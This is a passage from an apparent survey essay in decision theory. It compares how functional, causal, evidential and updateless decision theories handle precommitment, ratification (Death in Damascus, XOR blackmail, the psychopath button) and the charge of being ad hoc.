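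Parfit's example is convincing about most of what the drugged man does. If he smashes his own furniture, nobody would call that rational just because he had good reason to take the drug. It is less clear that ignoring the threat is irrational, since that is the one act that protects his family. An FDT agent might ignore the threat without any drug, if the robber could read her well enough to know that she would. The robber in Parfit's story cannot read the man this way, so the man needs a drug whose effects are visible. The example does show that a rational disposition does not make every act that expresses it rational. Defenders of FDT therefore need a narrower premise about acts on which other people's predictions depend, and that premise is close to FDT itself.

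### Is it the theory's fault if an agent can't bind herself?

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) draw the opposite lesson from cases where binding oneself helps. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is as bad for her as losing ten apples.

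Taking one more piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever Eve does about the others, she is better off taking the piece in front of her. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. The example contains no predictor and no twin, yet CDT and EDT both lead her to take every piece.

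Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and they don't blame the theories for this. On this view, a CDT agent who pays the mechanical blackmailer has reasoned correctly and merely lacks the useful ability to bind itself.

Meacham objects that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem with more options, and that doing well there wouldn't excuse the theory's recommendation in the original problem. He accepts that a disaster doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop in time without binding herself.

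He also shows that the excuse is dangerous for causal theorists, because it helps EDT more than CDT. In an example he takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, always bets on the Yankees and expects to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if she hears that she will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if she hears that she will lose. She expects to finish $7 behind.

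Causal theorists can use this case to show that EDT agents don't always end up richer. But an EDT agent who could bind herself before the announcements would commit to the Yankees and finish $7 ahead too. She would also commit to taking one box before seeing the contents of transparent boxes. If we excuse every loss that precommitment would prevent, EDT's losses in these cases no longer count against it, but CDT's loss to the predictor who acted before the agent's birth still does.

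### One commitment to cover every case

Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind herself, and he thinks theories like FDT arise from extending it. Uncontroversially, someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to take one box if she can do so before the prediction. Perhaps she should do this even if she doesn't know whether she will ever face the problem. We might then suggest that she bind herself to choose as successful agents do in any situation. With that commitment, she no longer needs to act blindly, because she can ask in each case what successful agents are disposed to do and choose accordingly. Schwarz places FDT, Meacham's cohesive theory and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory in this family.

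He doesn't think the pre-emptive step is justified, because someone who doesn't know which problem is coming might meet the demon of Newcomb's Revenge instead.

Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do it in time. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied therefore suggests making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made it will refuse the blackmailer, pay the driver and take Left in Bomb, as FDT recommends. But she can describe these acts as loyalty to her past self, without claiming that they are rational.

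Nothing outside her enforces her commitment, so it is a resolution. Schmied thinks people can make such resolutions and compares this one to deciding at night to get up early. He admits that whether anyone could keep it in front of a live bomb is an empirical question.

Schmied calls the benefit of the commitment tautological, since it covers only what it would be good to have committed to. But that leaves open whose beliefs to judge by, at what time, and which connections to take into account. A CDT agent who commits today for causal reasons has reason to cover predictions made from today onwards, but not the earlier one in retro blackmail. Schmied answers that humans hardly face this problem, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. He also treats the right way to reason about similar agents as a separate question, as MacDermott and colleagues do.

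Other people's commitments cause a further difficulty. One reader of Schmied's post wondered whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game. In this game one player proposes how to split the money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A reputation for accepting nothing less than $9 would be very profitable against a proposer who only wants as much money as possible. But if the proposer has committed herself to offering no more than $1, both get nothing. "Whatever it would have been good to commit to" has no clear meaning until we know what the others have committed to, and their choice may depend on ours in the same way.

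Schmied offers commitment theory only as a starting point. The proposal is part of a series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, in which Schmied goes on to defend the metaphysics behind the full theory.

### What can an FDT agent still gain by binding herself?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents "have no need" for binding precommitments. This is true in mechanical blackmail with a perfect predictor, where the blackmailer knows that an FDT agent will refuse, but not in general, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows.

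Because the driver misjudges 1% of honest hitchhikers, an FDT agent still expects to lose $10,990. If she could sign an enforceable contract in the desert that the driver would always recognize, she would be sure of rescue and lose only the $1,000. The contract would be worth $9,990 to her, even though she would pay in the city with or without it. If the driver's accuracy were only 60%, she would still pay, but she would expect to lose $400,600 without the contract, which would then be worth $399,600.

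Precommitment makes an agent's later act match her best plan and gives other people proof that it will. FDT achieves the match without a contract, but it can't supply the proof, because a good decision procedure isn't necessarily easier for others to recognize. The theorems by Demski and colleagues about updateless agents that never need to modify themselves don't cover this case, because they assume that an agent can imitate any modification well enough to be indistinguishable from a modified agent from the outside. A contract is useful to the hitchhiker because other people can distinguish it from an unenforced promise.

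FDT agents may also need protection against their future selves. Meacham mentions someone who expects to give in to drink if she goes to a bar, and someone who cares about other people's happiness now but expects to care only about money later. The policy of acting as you would have bound yourself to act works only if you still follow it when the time comes. Someone who doubts that she will has the same reason to precommit as a follower of any other theory.

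FDT therefore generalizes precommitment more than it replaces it. It extends the benefit of a well-timed commitment to agents who had no warning, and to agents whose choices were predicted too early for any commitment to affect the prediction. For a causal theorist, the analogy with precommitment fails in these cases, because she approves of commitment only for what it causes. She can accept that FDT agents act as if they had committed themselves and still ask why someone who never did so should act that way.

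## Can ratification do the same work?

Someone who can't bind herself in advance can still check whether a decision is ratifiable, meaning she would stand by it after making it. FDT's defenders think their theory makes this check unnecessary, so it matters what the check's inventor wanted it to achieve.

### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey set out the standard version of EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and added ratification to the second edition in 1983. He wanted EDT to stop recommending acts that are merely good news, without bringing causation into the theory. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, states the test precisely. Let a* be the decision to do *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative a′,

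> Des(a | a*) ≥ Des(a′ | a*)

Des is short for desirability, the expected utility that EDT gives an act. Here the agent calculates it supposing that she has finally decided on *a*. Jeffrey's summary was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

The test assumes that the agent sees some small chance of deciding on one thing and doing another, perhaps because she has a stroke on the way to the boxes. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees final decisions with 99% accuracy but knows nothing about such slips. If the agent has decided to take one box, box B is 99% likely to be full whatever she then does.

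| Final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 in each row, so it is the only ratifiable act. Ratification therefore makes EDT agree with CDT here, as Jeffrey intended. He thought two-boxing was correct and never offered ratification as a way to get the million.

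The result depends on the predictor not knowing about slips between decision and act. Jeffrey learned this from Bas van Fraassen, who suggested a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out her decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Even after deciding to confess, she would then regard her own silence as a sign that the other was silent too. Staying silent becomes the only ratifiable act, although Jeffrey still thought she should confess.

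The same change reverses the verdict in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees slips too, an agent who has decided on one box expects $990,000 from taking it and $11,000 from taking both, so one-boxing is ratifiable. With these payoffs, two-boxing comes out ahead only if she is about 99.9% sure that the predictor would have missed a slip. Sobel finds van Fraassen's prisoners hard to believe in, since the same sort of stroke or drug would have to affect both. A predictor who foresees what people physically do is easier to imagine.

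Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability without relying on slips. The agent supposes that she performs an act, updates her beliefs about the boxes, and then holds those beliefs fixed while she compares all her options. Two-boxing is again the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. But the agent has to identify which facts her act cannot influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid that kind of causal judgement.

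Skyrms also proves that an agent who knows she will maximize expected utility when she chooses, and knows how she will respond to anything she learns before then, must already be certain that she will do something ratifiable. If she faces a perfect predictor, she must therefore give one-boxing a probability of zero from the start. This fits a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares describe ratification as a way of pushing that probability to zero, so that an EDT agent can no longer consider one-boxing.

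Jeffrey later wrote, in *Chapter 4: Decision*, that ratifiability had "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he doubted that Newcomb's problem was a real decision problem. While someone deliberates, the probability that she will take both boxes should be free to move towards zero or one. But suppose she believes that box B is empty for 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers, and that 99% of people with an empty box are two-boxers. Together, these three figures imply that she is 50% likely to take both boxes, so she can't make up her mind without giving up one of the figures. The usual version of the problem gives only the first two, so this argument doesn't apply to it, though Jeffrey also found it hard to believe that those two would stay fixed while she deliberated.

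### Eells's metatickles

Ellery Eells used the tickle defence to try to get the same verdicts from EDT without changing its rule. His main premise was that a lesion can make someone smoke only by affecting her beliefs and desires.

The name of his defence comes from an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in his little finger just in case the million is in the box. Once he has noticed the tickle, his own choice gives him no further evidence. Few people get such tickles, but Eells thought that a full description of one's beliefs and desires, the "metatickle", would serve the same purpose. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in symbols. Let A be smoking, C having the lesion and T the metatickle:

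1. P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C). Given her beliefs and desires, the lesion makes no further difference to whether she smokes.
2. She knows T, so P(T) = 1, and therefore P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Independence runs in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).

Smoking is no longer bad news, and EDT recommends it. The same argument leads an EDT agent to take both boxes.

An agent who doesn't know her own desires can't use this argument, and the smoking lesion problem seems to describe such an agent. Eells therefore appealed to deliberation, in which the agent calculates, notices which way she is leaning, recalculates in light of that, and continues until nothing changes. He held that by then her choice would no longer be evidence about anything it didn't cause.

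Sobel grants that this would happen but argues that EDT can still go wrong. In his Popcorn Problem, a cinema-goer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, so it would be sensible to stay in her seat. She also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is some left. She thinks she is so suggestible that she will almost certainly go if and only if the signal influences her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends it. When she recalculates, she becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. By the time her choice no longer gives her further evidence, she is confident enough that there is popcorn to go and buy some.

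Jeffrey's test fails here too. Once she has decided to go, she would learn nothing about the popcorn from an accident that kept her in her seat, so going still looks best. If she had decided to stay and then found herself walking to the lobby, she would suspect that the signal was influencing her, so going looks better than staying. Only going is therefore ratifiable. According to Sobel, both repairs seemed promising because people had tested them on problems like Newcomb's, where one act is better whatever the state of the world.

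### Death in Damascus

Defenders of CDT have their own reasons for wanting such a test. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz describes an agent choosing between a white box and a black one. The agent thinks the white box has a 50% chance of holding a million dollars, so CDT values it at just over $500,000 and recommends it. But choosing it would make her almost certain that the predictor has put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. In the early 1980s, a popular response to such cases was to add a ratifiability requirement to CDT.

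Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus shows the limits of that response. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or you can pay to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city you would be in, and he must go there. You die if and only if you are in that city. He is a perfect predictor, and you know all this. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, value your life at $1,000 and the journey at $1. Multiplying both figures by 1,000 gives the amounts in Newcomb's problem and changes no verdict.

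| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Neither act is ratifiable. Whether you have decided to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, Death is in the city you chose, and you would do better to choose the other. An EDT agent avoids this difficulty by comparing staying and dying ($0) with fleeing and dying (−$1,000), so she stays. An FDT agent makes the same comparison, since she takes Death's prediction to depend on her decision function.

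Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce handle the instability with Skyrms's model of deliberation. As the agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better. In a continuous version, her probability for an act rises or falls at a rate proportional to its advantage in expected utility. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she will stay. She is then 90% sure that Death is in Damascus, so she values staying at $100,000 and fleeing at $899,000. These values are new information for her. Since she thinks of herself as someone who does what looks best, she should now be less confident that she will stay, and her confidence about where Death is should change too.

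The process stops when the two acts look equally good. Let *p* be her probability of staying, which is also her probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, so p = 0.5005. She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay.

It is less clear what she should then do. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what she should believe. If she can choose by a mental coin toss, she will want a coin weighted to match these probabilities. Death can foresee the result too, so she dies either way, and almost half the time she has also spent $1,000 on the journey.

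LessWrong's page *Death in Damascus* shows how someone could take money from a CDT agent in this position. As she chooses a city, a dealer offers her a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. An agent who doesn't update her beliefs while deciding will buy it. Once she has chosen, she realizes the ticket is worthless and sells it back for a cent. Deliberating first doesn't protect her, because at the equilibrium above she still values the ticket at about $5.50.

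Deliberation doesn't reliably bring EDT and CDT together either. Khan examines a proposal by Simon Huttegger, who combined Skyrms's model with Eells's idea so that the agent's choice gradually stops being evidence as she deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes however her choice stops being evidence. In Death in Damascus, when fleeing has a cost, the result can depend on the details of the process, and Khan finds no firm answer under one plausible account of those details.

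### A coin that Death can't predict

Arif Ahmed (2014) added a third option. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin to choose the city for you. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin, but not how it will land. You have an even chance of living if you buy it, but are certain to die if you choose for yourself.

A CDT agent refuses to pay $1 for the coin. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz considers someone who is completely undecided and so gives each city a 50% chance of being the one where Death is waiting. If her life is worth $1,000,000, she values each city at $500,000 and the coin at $499,999. If she thinks one city is more likely to be safe, she values that city at more than $500,000, so she never prefers the coin. An EDT or FDT agent compares certain death without the coin to an even chance of survival with it, and would pay almost $500,000 for it.

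Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse to buy the coin in practice. A causal theorist can reply that buying the coin doesn't change where Death is. If the coin sends the agent safely to Damascus, she would have been just as safe going there without buying it. This is true after the event, but she has to choose beforehand, when she knows that Death will be waiting in any city she picks without the coin.

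She can also question the example, which needs a Death who can predict every hesitation and mental coin toss but not the toss of one particular coin. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends CDT against Ahmed and notes that the story, like many supposed counterexamples, relies on an adversary with fantastic powers of prediction. But if that is a reason to distrust our judgement about the coin, it is also a reason to distrust whatever attracts people to two-boxing.

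A more constructive reply is that the coin refutes only some versions of CDT, as Levinstein and Soares concede in a footnote. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, had already proposed a rule that seems to handle it. The rule excludes an act if, on the supposition that you choose it, some alternative looks better and no chain of further switches, each at least as good as not switching, leads back to it. Among the remaining acts, you choose the one that has the best outcome on the supposition that the predictor foresaw it.

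In Newcomb's problem, this rule eliminates one-boxing, because someone who has chosen two boxes would not prefer one. In Death in Damascus, someone who has chosen either city would prefer the other, so both remain, and staying wins by $1,000. With Ahmed's coin, all three options remain, because someone who has chosen a city would rather have the coin than die, and the coin wins by $499,999. So a two-boxer can buy the coin if she accepts that a rational act may fail Jeffrey's test.

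This reply doesn't extend to Death on Olympus, another case from Levinstein and Soares. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free or make an expensive climb up Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods. On the scale used here, surviving in either city is worth $1,000,000 and dying in either is worth $0. Dying on Olympus is worth $500,000 overall, and surviving there is worth −$1,000.

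Wherever Death is, both cities are at least $1,000 better than Olympus. CDT therefore never recommends climbing Olympus, and Weirich's rule eliminates that option. EDT and FDT agents climb and collect $500,000, while CDT agents die in a city with nothing. Levinstein and Soares consider this a more general counterexample to CDT. But a committed two-boxer has already rejected this kind of reasoning, because climbing resembles one-boxing. Climbing is worse than the alternatives wherever Death is, and it pays well only because he has foreseen it.

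### The psychopath button

Andy Egan (2007) described a similar problem without a predictor. You can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. You would much prefer a world without them, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would rather live among psychopaths than die. If you now think you probably aren't one, then under simple CDT you should press. Neither act is ratifiable. If you decide to press, you conclude you are a psychopath and no longer want to press. If you decide not to, you conclude you are safe and want to press.

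Levinstein and Soares accept that Joyce's deliberative version of CDT comes close to the right answer. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth $1,000 to you, dying costs you $1,000,000, and all and only psychopaths press the button. Your deliberation settles when you give yourself a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a psychopath, because the expected gain and loss from pressing are then equal. You are then about 99.9% confident that you won't press. They point out that you might still toss a heavily weighted coin and occasionally press.

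On the reading they prefer, an FDT agent never presses the button. They take being a psychopath to consist partly in what one would do in various circumstances, which one's decision function determines. So when the agent imagines pressing it, she imagines being a psychopath.

They acknowledge in a footnote that psychopathy might instead bypass a person's reasoning and partly control her actions directly. They treat Joyce's Murder Lesion case this way. In that case, you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, and a fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. A miss is worth −30 and a hit 10. On their model, an FDT agent considers only the cases in which FDT's advice controls the act, and uses the original 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the agent shoots.

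In this model of the psychopath button, an FDT agent decides using her initial probability of being a psychopath. With the payoffs above, she presses if that probability is below about 0.1%. So FDT avoids the instability under both models, but the verdict Levinstein and Soares want depends on the arrow they draw from the decision function to psychopathy.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a problem in which neither Eells nor Jeffrey could help an EDT agent, and chose one that Soares and Fallenstein had devised. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She receives the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

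- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will not pay.

The name comes from "exclusive or", the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".

Paying does nothing about termites, but once an EDT agent has the letter, she treats paying as a sign that the house has no termites and refusing as a sign that it has them. She therefore expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses because her payment can't affect the termites. An FDT agent refuses because her decision affects only whether the letter comes. If the chance of termites is 10%, agents who would pay lose $100,900 on average and agents who would refuse lose $100,000.

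Eells's defence doesn't help, because the letter itself, rather than a hidden cause, links the payment to the termites, however well the agent knows her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification doesn't help either, since she "pays up even if she knows she is going to pay up". Whether that is true of Jeffrey's test depends on what the letter tracks when she decides one thing and does another.

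Suppose first that the predictor tracks her final decision. If she has received the letter and decided to pay, she has no termites. Accidentally failing to pay would save her $1,000, so paying is not ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, she has termites. Accidentally paying would cost her a further $1,000, so refusing is ratifiable.

Now suppose that the predictor tracks the act she performs, even when she slips and does something other than what she decided. Whatever she has decided, paying then means that the house is clean and refusing means that it is infested, so paying is the only ratifiable act.

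| Final decision | Act performed | Result if the letter tracks the decision | Result if the letter tracks the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Pay | Refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | Refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the second version and wrong about the first. Their wording favours the second, because the letter refers to what the agent is going to do and they stipulate that it is true. If she is unsure which version she faces, let *r* be the probability she would give, on learning of a slip, to the letter having tracked her act. If she has decided to pay, she expects to lose r × $1,000,000 by failing to pay, against $1,000 by paying. Paying is ratifiable if *r* is at least 0.1%, and by a similar calculation refusing is ratifiable only if *r* is at most 0.1%. To be sure of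 refusing, she must be more than 99.9% confident that the predictor didn't foresee the slip.

Skyrms's definition gives the better answer in both versions. If the agent pays, she has no termites, and holding that fixed, she would save $1,000 by refusing. If she refuses, she has termites, and paying would only add to her losses. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable act. But she gets this result by treating the termites as something her act can't influence, and anyone willing to do that could have used CDT from the start.

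### Stable choices and profitable ones

Ratification is meant to make deliberation end in a stable choice. CDT agents need help with this because the value they give an act can change as they become more confident of performing it, as in Death in Damascus. FDT agents don't have this problem because they don't use that confidence when they compare their options. This is convenient, but EDT agents with fixed conditional probabilities have the same advantage. They need ratification only if they want to give CDT's answers.

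Ratifiability matters in game theory, where Skyrms connects it with equilibrium. If each player learns privately which ratifiable act she will perform, none of them has a reason to do anything else. A ratifiable choice can still be a poor one, as Skyrms's Nice Demon shows. The demon has predicted which of two acts you will choose. If you do as predicted, you get $1 for the first act or $2 for the second, and otherwise you get nothing. Both acts are ratifiable. If you start out 90% sure that you will choose the first, you value it at 90 cents and the second at 20 cents. If you then deliberate as Joyce recommends, you become steadily more confident that you will choose the first act, and you settle for $1. An FDT agent who thinks the demon has modelled her decision function compares $1 with $2 and chooses the second act.

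## When is a decision theory tailored ad hoc to its dilemmas?

When people call part of a theory ad hoc, they usually mean that someone added it to deal with one awkward case and has no other reason to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT needs no such additions, but some critics suspect that they shaped the whole theory around a few favourite cases. Philosophers of science have long debated what is wrong with ad hoc hypotheses, and their debate helps to separate several complaints that decision theorists make when they call a theory ad hoc.

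### Ad hoc hypotheses in science

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory from a failed prediction by adding a hypothesis, provided this makes the theory easier to test. In the early 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Some suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. If they had said only that Newton's law has an exception for Uranus, they would have saved the theory without predicting anything.

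In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole series of theories. He called a series progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only accommodate known facts. He thought a revision that predicted something new could still be ad hoc if it was unrelated to the ideas guiding the rest of the series.

Followers of Lakatos held that only new predictions support a theory. According to *State of the field*, a survey of work on prediction, philosophers who stress prediction now claim only that it supports a theory more than accommodation does. A theory accommodates evidence when the theorist built it with that evidence in mind. A known fact can still count as a prediction if the theorist didn't consider it when building the theory.

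Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a statistical explanation of why ad hoc theories tend to predict badly in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). Suppose ten measurements lie scattered around a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it will follow the measurement errors as well as the trend, so it will probably predict the next measurement badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. Forster and Sober used a result by Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data. The estimate is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best curve in the family gives to the data, minus one for each adjustable number. An extra adjustable number is therefore worth adding only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

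### Five complaints and a test

Someone who calls a decision theory ad hoc might have any of five complaints in mind:

- Switching: the agent follows one theory in some dilemmas and another theory in others.
- Adding a clause: the theorist gives the rule an exception or extra condition for one class of dilemmas.
- Adding a procedure: the rule stays the same, but the agent needs a further step outside it, such as binding herself beforehand or checking her decision afterwards.
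- Fitting the rule: the theorist chooses the rule because it gives the verdicts she already favoured.
- Fitting the model: the theorist keeps the rule but adjusts her description of each dilemma until the rule gives the answer she wants.

The clearest example of switching is an agent who follows EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion. In the early lottery, which assigns decision functions before the predictor studies anyone, her average earnings from the two problems total $990,000 + $501,000 = $1,491,000, the same as an FDT agent's. An EDT agent earns $1,490,000 and a CDT agent $512,000.

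Her list doesn't tell her what to do in a new case such as XOR blackmail. There, an honest predictor's letter links her payment to whether she has termites. EDT recommends paying and CDT recommends refusing. The case resembles Newcomb's problem because there is a predictor, and the smoking lesion because the harm is already in place. If she follows EDT whenever she faces a predictor, she pays $1,000 without affecting whether she has termites. If she follows EDT only when the outcome she cares about depends on a prediction, she refuses. But then she is no longer choosing from a list, and her principle is close to FDT.

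We also learn very little from her success in the first two problems. CDT and EDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the twin prisoner's dilemma, three of the four dilemmas that dominate this debate. By switching between the theories, she can produce any of the eight possible combinations of verdicts on these three. Someone who favoured two-boxing, abstaining and cooperating could get those verdicts just as easily. In Parfit's hitchhiker, however, switching cannot make her pay on arrival, because both theories recommend refusing.

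Yudkowsky and Soares give a good example of an added clause. An EDT agent can't consider an act she is certain she won't perform, such as taking $100 when she is sure to take $1. Defenders of EDT reply that a sensible agent is never certain, since a cosmic ray might make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that anyone affected by a cosmic ray must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so she values it at −$900 and takes the $1.

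A usable test for a change of this kind is whether it has support apart from the case that prompted it and settles cases that its author didn't build it for. The condition about cosmic rays passes. People do sometimes slip, and the condition helps give a definite answer in the hospital case. The repair fails because that answer is terrible, not because the repair is ad hoc. It would become ad hoc if someone saved it by stipulating that slips never lead to hospital bills.

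The test is weaker in decision theory than in astronomy. Observers could check with a telescope whether Neptune was there, but no observation can show whether refusing to pay a blackmailer is rational. We can check whether a theory gives a verdict on a new case, but Lakatos also wanted some of the new predictions to come true, and decision theorists have no agreed way to check whether a verdict is correct.

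### Four theories under the test

| Complaint | CDT with precommitment | EDT with ratification | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | No | No | No | No |
| Adding a clause | No | No | No | Not in general, though some proof-based versions "play chicken" |
| Adding a procedure | Yes, binding oneself in time | Yes, checking a final decision | No | No |
| Fitting the rule | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
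| Fitting the model | Seldom, since experiments can check causal arrows | Sometimes, over whether predictors foresee slips | Often, over logical arrows | Often, over the prior and logical connections |
| Best defence | CDT itself recommends binding | Stable decisions matter in every problem | One reason explains every arrow | Planning ahead makes sense without predictors |

Yudkowsky and Soares complain about "ad-hoc precommitments", but this phrase confuses what an agent does with what a theorist does. An agent who precommits because she expects blackmail is responding to that occasion, but her theory stays the same, because CDT already recommends precommitting whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Precommitment therefore passes the first part of the test, and it settles every case in which the agent has enough warning. CDT agents still lose to predictors who studied them before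 they could precommit, but this is a limit on what precommitment can achieve, not a sign that the theory is tailored.

Ratification has a rationale independent of Newcomb's problem, although Jeffrey's adding it to make EDT take both boxes can make the theory look more ad hoc. If an agent would want to reverse a decision as soon as she had made it, she has a reason to keep deliberating, whether or not anyone has predicted her choice. Skyrms also connected ratifiable acts to equilibrium in game theory, which gives ratification further support. EDT with ratification has more difficulty with the second part of the test. In Death in Damascus no option is ratifiable, and in XOR blackmail the theory's recommendation depends on whether the letter tracks the agent's decision or her act.

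We could rescue the EDT agent from XOR blackmail by making her certain that she will refuse, so that she can no longer consider paying. This fix is ad hoc by any standard. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Joyce, object that someone must first identify refusing as the best act and then train her to expect it of herself. The fix therefore can't explain why refusing is right, because it already assumes that it is.

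An example in which the earlier formula did badly prompted UDT's change from choosing single responses to choosing whole policies. Even so, the change passes both parts of the test. Making a single plan that covers every contingency is a familiar idea in game theory, and UDT applies it to problems unrelated to the original example. The prior is harder to defend. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays if she thinks she is unlikely enough to meet a second predictor who rewards people for refusing. A theorist who may choose the prior after hearing the problem can therefore obtain either verdict. To answer this complaint, UDT needs a way to fix the prior beforehand.

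### Did FDT's builders fit the rule?

Because Yudkowsky was looking for a rule that would one-box and smoke, those two verdicts are accommodations and give FDT only limited support.

Defenders can reply that the rule, unlike a list of verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, also applies to problems it was not designed for. An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer who has foreseen her response. She also refuses in XOR blackmail, a problem Soares and Fallenstein published five years after Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT agents form voting coalitions. If a thousand citizens use the same reasoning to decide whether to vote, an FDT agent among them treats her decision as settling a thousand votes instead of one.

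This reply shows that FDT is more than a list of verdicts. It is less clear how much the new verdicts support it, because the blackmail cases resemble the ones its developers started from. People who follow a rule of acting as they would have bound themselves to act will obviously refuse ordinary blackmail. The theory's defenders also chose which new problems to publish. Soares and Fallenstein devised XOR blackmail while looking for a case that EDT handles badly, whereas astronomers testing a prediction can't choose which planets exist.

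Schwarz rejects the blackmail verdict. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nobody will ever blackmail her again. He thinks she should obviously pay. He also admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement "from neutral premises". Without such premises, nobody can yet count a consequence of the theory as a successful prediction, even if the theory was not designed to produce it.

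If the verdicts a theory wasn't designed to give count as evidence about it, then all of them must count. FDT's designers didn't set out to recommend taking the box with the bomb in it, or having children whose existence makes their parent miserable, but it recommends both. Its defenders can't cite its verdict on blackmail as a success and dismiss its verdict on Bomb as a quirk unless they have another standard for telling good verdicts from bad ones. They propose judging by how much utility FDT agents get, but causal decision theorists dispute that standard too.

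FDT's unpopular verdicts do help it in one respect, because they show that it isn't overfitted to what most people think. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the rule even though most people reject its answer about the transparent boxes. A theorist fitting a rule to popular opinion would have added an exception for boxes one can see into.

A general theorem favouring FDT would also give it more support that doesn't depend on particular cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because Joyce assumes that someone who supposes an act is certain, under that supposition, that the act occurs. When an FDT agent supposes that her decision function returns "refuse", the blackmailer probably makes no demand under that supposition, so she probably never refuses one.

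### Do they fit the model?

FDT applies the same rule in every case, but its verdicts depend on the arrows in the graph that someone draws for each problem. A theorist who could draw the arrows as she liked could produce all eight combinations of verdicts on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the twin prisoner's dilemma, just like the agent who switches between theories. Her adjustments would be harder to notice because she would make them in the graph and leave the rule unchanged.

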